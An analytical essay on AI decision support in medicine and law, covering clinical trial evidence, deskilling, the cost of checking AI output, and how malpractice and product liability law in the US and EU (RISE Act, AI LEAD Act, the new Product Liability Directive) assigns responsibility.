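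*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had given an AI decision-support tool to a random half of the clinicians. Outside doctors rated a sample of the records without knowing who had used AI. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the raters, so an independent test was desirable.

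This result depended on coaching as well as the model. In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues for whom the tool ran without displaying them. Penda reviewed the warnings, found them generally sound, and started coaching. Managers told each clinician how often they ended a visit with a red warning unresolved and how they compared with their peers. Unresolved warnings then fell substantially. The share of visits that triggered a red warning at any point also dropped, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the feedback.

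The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. The final version checks each part of the record as the clinician finishes it and returns a result in under three seconds on average.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The AI tool improved the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans that clinicians recorded, but it did not clearly help patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible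 range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. According to Epocrates, detecting a modest benefit in a setting like this would take more than 100,000 patients.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. It judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28% of cases. The larger problem at Penda was therefore that clinicians did not fully follow good advice.

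When an AI checks a plan the clinician has already made, the harm from a bad warning is limited because the clinician has to change the plan deliberately. If the AI misses something, the patient is roughly where they would have been without it. But when an AI writes the first draft, an unnoticed error goes straight into the record. One Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who would "have just gone home" without the tool, and whose diagnosis a specialist later confirmed.

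### Does routine use of AI erode skill?

Doctors who use AI to find polyps may become worse at finding them unaided, and would then be less able to catch the ones the AI misses. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which software can highlight growths on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

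The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so this was not a case of beginners failing to learn. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study was observational and that the two groups of patients differed. It is also unclear whether chance alone decided who had an unassisted examination after the software arrived, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. (One of the known differences makes the result harder to dismiss. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have gone up.)

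A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. That final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among experienced doctors, the rate changed little, from 28.3% before AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward.

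The Norwegian researchers planned their comparison in advance and followed the same doctors throughout, which makes their study somewhat more convincing. But some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. Skill loss is still a reasonable worry, especially for trainees who have never worked without AI, but these two studies don't establish that it is common or lasting.

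### What it costs to check

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the good results in breast screening and the disappointing ones with GPT-4.

The table applies the idea to four kinds of output.

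| Output | Cost of checking it | Errors that are harder to find | A fair demand on the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citation | About a minute to confirm that the case exists, longer to read it | A real case that says something else, or a missing argument | Look up every citation and read the cases that matter |
| Mark on a scan | A look at the marked area | A cancer with no mark | Judge each mark and read the rest of the scan |
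| Sepsis risk score | An examination tests the patient's condition, but not the score's accuracy | A score that works badly for the hospital's patients | Treat the patient on clinical grounds and report odd results |
| Long task by an AI agent | Minutes for the final result, perhaps hours for every step | A wrong step that the final result conceals | Approve the steps that are hard to undo |

Checking the risk score is the clearest example of a task no individual can do. A doctor might notice after a few weeks that most of the Epic sepsis tool's alerts were false. The cases it missed are much harder to notice because no alert appears, and finding them requires the hospital's records.

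An AI agent's work is hard to check when it involves many steps. Suppose a hospital's agent takes 300 actions to clear a backlog of referrals. At a minute each, checking them all would take five hours, which may be most of the time the hospital hoped to save. Reading the final summary takes a few minutes but might not reveal that the agent opened the wrong patient's record early on and relied on it afterwards. Computers can help check some agent work, such as by running tests on new code. Where they can't, the hospital can fairly ask a doctor to approve each cancelled appointment or changed prescription, but not to vouch for every step.

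### Training and better design

David Toro-Tobon, a Mayo Clinic researcher, and a colleague argued in The BMJ that keeping a clinician "in the loop" is a flawed safeguard because most doctors have not been trained to examine AI output. He told DHI's *What does the tug of war between AI innovation and regulation mean* (2026) that "our workforce is not really ready to assume that responsibility". He wants developers and health systems to share accountability with the doctor.

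Training doctors to use AI could make them more ready to use its good advice without making them better at rejecting its bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors may have gained more from AI when they also had training in it or used it in a collaborative workflow. But the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, and the planted errors still misled them. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped without being sufficient.

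General warnings about AI may not help someone who can't tell when it has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students diagnosed cases before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. The students who did worse apparently did not recognise that the AI had made them less accurate. Penda's coaching was more specific than a general warning because it showed clinicians what had happened with their own patients.

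Explanations of an AI's reasoning do not always help professionals catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Changing the order of work looks more promising. A clinic can have doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as Penda in effect does, or hide the AI's result until a second stage, as ScreenTrustCAD did. This doesn't eliminate the problem, since the physicians who used CORA also answered first and still gave up correct answers. A hospital could test its own arrangement by planting known errors in practice cases and counting how many its doctors catch.

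### When the reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone"

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little real control over it. The person shields the technology and the companies behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, lost control. Elish argued that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and their situation.

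A professional is in a moral crumple zone if they are likely to take the blame for an error and lacked something essential for catching it, such as information or time, with no reasonable way to get it. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* do not meet this test, because they could have looked up the invented cases in minutes and had full authority to remove them. A radiologist in the Swedish trial does not meet it either, because they had the scan, the training and a lighter workload.

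The description fits a doctor well if their hospital's chatbot switches to a generic model without notice. It also fits a clinician whose hospital blames them for missing sepsis when the hospital had never tested the alert that failed to go off.

In many cases, a professional can reasonably be expected to catch some AI errors but not others. A doctor whose AI scribe erases the audio can fairly be held responsible for missing a plainly wrong drug name in the note. It is much less fair to blame the doctor for missing one invented detail from a long conversation when the only recording is gone. It also matters whether the hospital allows enough time for review. If a review takes ten minutes and the hospital allows two, the doctor can't fix that alone.

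Professionals could abuse the idea by claiming they were powerless when they had skipped a check they had the time and means to do. A doctor who decides on their own to use a general chatbot also had a choice, unlike a colleague whose hospital requires the tool.

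## Who pays when a professional relies on a wrong output

The person blamed for an AI's mistake is not always the one who pays for it. Suppose the hospital chatbot switches to its generic model without notice and recommends twice the right dose of a blood thinner. The doctor prescribes that dose, and the patient has a serious bleed. In the United States, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice, the hospital for negligence, and the product maker and model developer under product liability law. State law governs most of these claims, and each requires the patient to prove something different.

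### The claim against the doctor

A malpractice claim depends on whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same speciality would have done with the resources available. The liability chapter of the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) applies this standard to a doctor who receives AI advice. In its example, a patient has chronic migraines. "Oldrug" is the standard treatment, while "Newdrug" may work much better but can have severe side effects. The AI recommends one of the drugs, the doctor prescribes one, and the patient is harmed because the prescribed drug was the wrong choice.

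| The AI recommends | The doctor prescribes | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Oldrug | Oldrug | No |
| Oldrug | Newdrug | Yes |
| Newdrug | Oldrug | No |
| Newdrug | Newdrug | Yes |

The AI's advice makes no difference to the result. A doctor who worries about lawsuits should therefore follow the AI only when it confirms the usual treatment, which wastes the advice whenever it is better than usual practice. According to the handbook, the last row should change first. Once enough competent doctors follow AI recommendations, doing so becomes an accepted practice that a doctor can cite in their defence. The third row should change more slowly, because courts usually protect doctors who follow an older practice that a respectable minority of the profession still supports.

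The patient with the bleed has a good case against the doctor, since a competent doctor would probably notice a double dose of a common drug. The case would be weaker if the error were a small miscalculation for an unfamiliar drug, the hospital had told doctors to use the chatbot, and nothing on the screen showed that a different model had answered.

Potential jurors do not seem to reason quite as the table predicts. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed medical experts often decide in effect whether a doctor fell short. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a standard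 or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

The 1,202 Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose, and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the doctor who accepted the advice averaged 5.16 and the one who rejected it 5.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The German public and 248 German doctors also judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, and showed no clear preference when the advice was nonstandard.

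These results suggest that doctors may face less legal risk from following unusual AI advice than the older legal analysis implies. But the differences are small, and participants rated only a short written story. In real American cases, experts testify about the standard of care, a judge may end the case before a jury hears it, and most disputes settle.

Clients who sue their lawyers usually also have to prove that they would have won, or at least done better, without the lawyer's error. If the client's case in *Flycatcher* was hopeless, for example, the client might recover very little in a malpractice claim over the default judgment. A court's fine on the lawyer does not compensate the client either.

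### When the AI was right and the doctor overruled it

When a radiologist wrongly dismisses an AI's warning, the records may show that the software found the problem in time, which helps the patient's lawyer. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how much this evidence matters in a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*. They gave each of 1,334 American adults one of two invented lawsuits, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

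Within each lawsuit, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that the control version did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used AI, which either flagged the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants learned the AI's error rate. Everyone then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. The researchers counted "no" as siding with the plaintiff, the patient or family suing.

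Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that participants sided with the plaintiff more often when the AI had flagged the problem the radiologist missed than when it had agreed that nothing was wrong. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. The radiologist had made the same mistake in every version.

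Some of this extra blame is reasonable, since a warning is a reason to look again, but how strong a reason depends on how often the warnings are false. Suppose the software flags 100 scans for bleeding, and only ten of those patients have a bleed. A radiologist who overrules 91 of the flags and misses one bleed was right 90 times, but the jury hears about the missed bleed.

Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with it. That gives radiologists a reason to want good figures on false alarms. If the vendor doesn't publish these figures and the hospital hasn't measured them, a radiologist's lawyer may struggle to show the jury that dismissing an alert was ordinary practice. The repeal of the American model-card rule could therefore make it harder for doctors to defend themselves.

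In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), the same team gave 282 people another version of the brain bleed case to test whether the order of work matters. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one workflow, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result.

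Among participants told that the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told of two readings. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the figures give 41%. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent view first, or for looking twice. The study cannot separate these explanations because the radiologist did both in the two-reading version.

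Reading first without AI is legally cautious, and it is also one of the more promising ways to keep the AI from influencing a professional's judgement. But it takes time, and more than half of the participants still found against the radiologist who did it. The radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times, so the result concerns blame and doesn't show whether reading first improves accuracy.

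The participants read a summary. Unlike real jurors, they did not deliberate, hear competing experts or set damages. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how AI's involvement shifts opinion than of how often radiologists would lose in court.

Even so, a few lost cases can be enough to change how doctors practice. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans and tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. His colleague Grayson Baird points out that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests, and everyone shares the cost. In the example with 100 flagged scans, a radiologist who never overruled the software would send 90 people without a bleed for further tests. That radiologist would be safer from one kind of lawsuit but would no longer provide the independent check the hospital is paying for.

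Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the person using the technology controls it, the same mistake that creates a moral crumple zone.

### The claim against the hospital

A hospital may have to pay for its doctor's negligence or for its own. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work. If the doctor who prescribed the double dose is an employee and is liable, the hospital is liable too, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, whom this rule does not cover. Under a theory called apparent authority, the patient may still be able to sue the hospital if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient relied on that.

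A claim that the hospital itself was negligent is the more interesting one, because it can cover decisions that the doctor could not make. Courts already expect hospitals to check a doctor's competence before letting them practise there, and periodically afterwards. The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* suggests that a patient could extend this duty to AI by arguing that a hospital which adopts a tool is in a sense hiring it. The handbook found no reported decision on such facts as of 2024.

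The patient with the bleed could argue that the hospital never asked what happens when the specialised model is unavailable, never tested the chatbot's doses and had nobody watching for changes. One version of the legal test compares the hospital with the average hospital. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they have evaluated its accuracy, so a hospital that hadn't evaluated a sepsis alert would already look unusual. But a hospital that hadn't evaluated a chatbot could say, perhaps truthfully, that most others hadn't either.

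### The claim against the companies

Under product liability law, liability depends on whether the product was defective. In most states a patient can allege a manufacturing defect (this item differs from its design), a design defect (the whole product line is unsafe) or an inadequate warning. For a design defect, many courts require the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The patient in the chatbot case could propose an easy one, an on-screen message whenever the generic model takes over.

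Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices can, in most states, meet their duty to warn about risks by warning the doctor rather than the patient. Courts reason that the doctor knows the patient, understands the technical information and decides whether the product is suitable. If the maker gave the doctor an adequate warning, the patient's warning claim against the maker fails, and the patient has to show instead that the doctor misused the information.

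The rule makes sense for a drug that can damage the liver, because the doctor can order a liver test, choose another drug or tell the patient what to look out for. It makes less sense for a vague notice that a chatbot "may produce inaccurate results". A court could find such a warning inadequate, and then the rule would not protect the maker. It also would not protect a maker that never told anyone about the fallback model, and it does not apply to a claim that the design itself was unsafe. It is unclear how far courts will extend the rule from drugs and devices to general-purpose software.

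All of this assumes the chatbot is a product. American courts have traditionally treated software as a service, according to Lanphear, a Reed Smith lawyer who writes from the perspective of companies facing these claims. That often prevents a patient from using strict liability, under which a company pays for a defect even if it was careful. The patient would have to prove carelessness instead, which usually means obtaining and understanding the developer's internal records.

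Two American cases show how differently judges can apply product liability law to software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a pretrial risk score was not a product and treated it as closer to information and advice. New Jersey judges used the score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over a chatbot app that a teenager had used before his suicide, but only where the claims concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled before any verdict. A wrong dose is hard to place under either ruling because it is information, but it came from a design that silently substituted one model for another.

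The model developer can also argue that it only supplied a component. The supplier of a component that is not defective is generally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product, unless the supplier took a substantial part in that work. OpenAI could make this argument about Whisper, which Nabla built into its note-taking tool, although a patient might answer that a model that invents sentences is itself defective.

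FDA review can also limit a device maker's liability. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state claims against the maker. It had earlier declined to extend this protection to devices cleared through the 510(k) route, so the makers of most AI devices can still be sued. Makers of software exempt from FDA review have no approval to rely on.

If the patient wins against several defendants, state law also determines how they split the damages. Suppose the damages are $1 million and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the product maker, a small company that has since gone bankrupt. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient loses $200,000. In a state with full joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the doctor and the hospital, who must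 cover the bankrupt company's share. A contract may then change who pays, for instance if the hospital promised to indemnify the vendor.

Product liability does much less for people who lose only money, because the economic loss rule generally limits it to injury and damage to property other than the product itself. A client whose lawyer relied on an invented case, or a retailer whose chatbot promised the wrong returns period, would usually have to sue for breach of contract, professional negligence or misrepresentation.

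### Sampson v. HeartWise

One of the few decisions on this kind of chain, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Alabama Supreme Court, 2023), concerns fairly simple software. According to the opinion, Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died eight months earlier, at 56, of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether others had inherited it. The clinic belonged to Isaac Health, a company owned by two family doctors, and used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise.

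The clinic's staff gave Sampson up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise in Texas. HeartWise's employees typed them into its software, which compared each with a set of protocols and marked it "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise looked at the report before it went back to the clinic. One of the clinic's doctors had read the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and judged it normal. The software also marked the ultrasound measurements normal. According to that doctor, nobody interpreted the ultrasound images themselves while Sampson was alive.

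In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. His mother testified that the nurse essentially gave him a clean bill of health. Sampson collapsed and died on 5 October. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued for wrongful death. The trial court ruled for every defendant before trial. The state's Supreme Court upheld part of that ruling and reversed the rest.

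| Defendant | Allegation | Supreme Court's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartWise | Negligence | Dismissal upheld | The alleged errors were in medical care, which was the doctors' job |
| HeartWise | Fraud | Revived | A jury could find that Sampson relied on HeartWise's website |
| Clinic | Fraud | Dismissal upheld | He saw the waiting-room sign and brochures only after deciding to come |
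| Clinic and doctors | Negligence | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to dismiss it |

HeartWise's licence agreement only partly explains why the developer escaped liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the outcome to the agreement, which left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement said that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court used it to work out what each party had promised to do. But the court also accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software, and that a material mistake in its report could foreseeably injure a patient.

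Alicia Sampson accused HeartWise of failings such as misreading the electrocardiogram and not referring her husband to a heart specialist. Her negligence claim failed largely because she did not allege that HeartWise had entered the data wrongly, that its protocols were inaccurate or that it had designed the programme badly. The court also saw no evidence of these faults. Her own cardiology expert said the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it. He told HeartWise's lawyer that he was criticising the clinic, not HeartWise.

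A patient with evidence that the software was faulty might therefore have done better against the same licence term. The injured chatbot patient, for example, would allege that the product maker designed a silent fallback, and designing one is not a medical decision. The case is also a limited guide to AI, because HeartWise's software applied fixed protocols and the decision binds only Alabama's courts.

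The fraud allegation may be the more useful warning to developers. HeartWise's contract with the clinic stated that doctors made the decisions, while its brochure promised patients a programme that "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". A company that tells doctors its product is only a tool but promises the public more can lose the benefit of the first statement. But the evidence that Sampson relied on the website was thin. One justice dissented on this point, noting that Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister. The ruling only let the allegation continue. It did not find that HeartWise had deceived anyone or that the doctors were negligent.

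### Two opposite bills in Congress

Two bills in the US Senate would replace some of this uncertainty with national rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in June 2025 to protect developers when professionals use their products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) three months later to make developers easier to sue.

| Question | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
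|---|---|---|
| What is the basic rule? | A developer is immune if a "learned professional" used the product to serve a client and the developer met the disclosure conditions | A developer is liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises or an unreasonably dangerous defect |
| What must the developer disclose? | A public model card and model specification, plus clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes | Whatever instructions and warnings a reasonably prudent person would give |
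| When does protection end? | For recklessness or wilful misconduct, and in some cases for late updates | No general immunity |
| What happens to hospitals and professionals? | They remain subject to existing law | They share the developer's liability if they substantially modify the product or deliberately misuse it, and may stand in for an absent developer |
| What may contracts say? | No rule | Terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability are unenforceable |
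| What happens to state law? | It cannot override the immunity, but fraud claims survive | States may give stronger protection |

RISE's disclosure conditions are stricter than most current practice. The model specification includes the hidden instructions that shape a product's behaviour. The developer may withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give a written reason for each omission. It must also update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. If a patient were injured on day ten, the developer would still be immune, and the bill does not require anyone to notify the hospital.

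The bill also does not specify who bears the developer's share of the damages. In the $1 million example, the result is the same whether the product maker is immune or bankrupt. Either the patient loses $200,000, or the doctor and the hospital pay it.

RISE defines a learned professional as someone who has specialised training, holds a licence or similar authorisation, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises "independent professional judgment when using tools", including AI. A doctor who approves the chatbot's doses without checking them plainly meets the first three requirements. The fourth can be read in two ways. If it describes the kind of job the person holds, any practising doctor meets it, and the developer is immune even when the doctor didn't check the dose. If it describes what the doctor did for this patient, a doctor who didn't check the dose fails to meet it, and the developer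 can be sued.

The second reading fits the words better, since they refer to judgement "when using tools" and the other three parts already cover the person's qualifications. But it would lead to strange lawsuits, in which a doctor's defence against malpractice would help the developer claim immunity. The patient would argue that the doctor accepted the output without thinking about it, and the doctor would insist on having used careful judgement. The developer would have to base its claim on conduct it had never seen. It might add a box for doctors to tick, but a tick wouldn't prove that the doctor had used judgement. Congress could avoid the problem by specifying what counts as evidence of judgement and who must produce it.

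The immunity would at least apply only when a professional is involved. It would not cover the retailer's customer service tool or a chatbot that advises the public directly. It also would not seem to cover software that renews a prescription without a doctor's approval.

The AI LEAD Act treats every AI system as a product, which settles the dispute over software. In a design claim, the injured person must normally show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In a warning claim, they must normally show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. A product that breaks a safety law is defective with respect to the risks that law addresses, but compliance is only evidence in the developer's favour. A court may also infer a defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. Lanphear objects that it is hard to say what "ordinarily" happens with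 a large model, whose behaviour varies with its training, safeguards, setting and prompt.

The bill judges a warning by what an ordinary user of the product would know. If the user is a doctor, this standard probably allows something like the learned intermediary rule. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so a retailer that lost $16,000 on wrong answers about returns could sue the developer if it proved a defect or carelessness. A contract that capped the developer's liability at an unreasonably low figure would no longer block the claim.

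Hospitals and doctors are "deployers" under this bill, and they can normally leave a lawsuit under the Act if the developer is before the court, able to pay and solely at fault. But if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the court may hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. This protects patients, but it is a serious risk for a two-doctor clinic that bought its AI scribe from a start-up. The clinic could seek reimbursement from the developer, but it would recover little if the developer had no money. Doctors would still face ordinary malpractice claims, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

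The Senate referred each bill to a committee, and neither has become law. Both will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lummis and Durbin leave the Senate that day, so RISE would need a new lead sponsor, while Hawley could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act himself. Lanphear thought the AI LEAD Act was unlikely to pass as written, but saw it as part of a wider move towards treating software as a product.

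### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for that product.

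An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the injured person shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also usually defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

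The directive applies fairly well to the silent fallback. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates and other changes under its control, so the product maker could not avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot was safe when the hospital bought it. The model developer may also be liable if its model was a defective component that made the whole product defective. Neither company can use a contract term to exclude its liability to the patient.

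If a product was defective, a doctor's mistake does not reduce what the patient can recover from the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pay in full, and national law determines whether it can recover a contribution from the doctor or the hospital. This is nearly the reverse of RISE, under which a professional's involvement protects the developer.

It is less clear how courts will treat a chatbot that works as designed but gives a bad answer. Under the directive, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old law that bad advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a painful reaction. A developer might compare its chatbot's answers to the column. The patient would reply that nobody wrote the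 chatbot's answer, and that software that calculates a dangerous dose has failed at its function. The patient's argument seems stronger for a tool sold to recommend doses than for a general chatbot.

The directive does not govern doctors or hospitals when they only use a product. In 2011 the Court of Justice considered the case of a boy burned by a defective heated mattress during surgery at a French hospital. It held that the old directive did not cover the hospital's liability as a provider of care, and that France could make the hospital pay without proof of fault. Claims against professionals therefore still depend on each country's law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault against both users and developers of AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

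A hospital can still count as a manufacturer under the new directive if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into use. Lawyers' clients gain almost nothing from the directive, because it covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. A European client who loses a case over an invented precedent will still have to sue the lawyer.

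## Proposals for dividing the duties

Liability law mostly decides who pays after a patient or client is harmed. Four proposals address who should prevent the harm. A US senator would rely on the professional, while groups representing hospitals and clinicians would rely on the developer. The American Medical Association (AMA) would divide the work by role. A law professor would have developers test medical AI until doctors no longer need to check every output. Some of these advocates speak for people who would gain from the result, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to look closely at the duties they leave to others.

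### The professional as the final check

Senator Cynthia Lummis wants doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers who use AI to keep the legal duty to verify its output and stand behind their advice. Her proposed RISE Act, described in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), would give developers immunity if they publish enough about a product for professionals to judge it. She argues that developers face a different liability standard in each state, even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that this discourages investment in tools for professionals.

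This proposal has much in its favour. The professional can examine the patient or read the client's contract, which the developer can't, and already has a licence and relevant training. The client also knows whom to hold accountable. Some checks, such as looking up a legal citation, are easy for the professional. And if developers left the professional market for fear of lawsuits, many doctors would probably keep using general chatbots, which come with less information about medical use.

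But professionals may be unable to verify a tool's advice even when they have a duty to. In experiments, doctors often accepted wrong advice even after training, and nobody can check a sepsis score's accuracy by examining one patient. Lummis can reply that disclosure is meant to solve this problem, because a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses can look out for them or refuse to use it. Disclosure works for a specific weakness, such as the developer having tested the tool only on adults. However, under the bill, developers are to document the failures they know about, so a developer that tests less has less to disclose and might keep its immunity unless it was reckless.

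AI developers would benefit most from Lummis's bill, though she is not a party to these lawsuits. Patients and clients would benefit only if the disclosures changed what professionals do. The American model-card rule was short-lived and produced little evidence on whether disclosures have that effect. The bill also would not help the furniture retailer's customers, who use the chatbot without a licensed professional.

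### The developer as the party that knows the system

In October 2026, groups representing care providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. They argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Bettelheim reports that hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box", so they too generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance.

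The best argument for this proposal is that a developer can find a fault once and fix it for every customer. A thousand hospitals that each test the same product will repeat much of the same work, and a two-doctor clinic can't do that work at all. Only the developer can retrain the model, and it has more reason to look for faults if it has to pay for them.

The main difficulty is that a tool's accuracy depends on where people use it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A developer could have caught that by testing at several sites. But a developer could not have foreseen the change in patients that led Michigan's hospital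 to switch off its sepsis alerts in 2020, and it can't see from its own offices whether nurses have stopped responding to an alert.

Providers could answer that developers should monitor their products with data from hospitals. This seems right, and hospitals could then leave the analysis to developers, but they would still have to collect the data, including what later happened to the patients, and their staff would still have to act on warnings.

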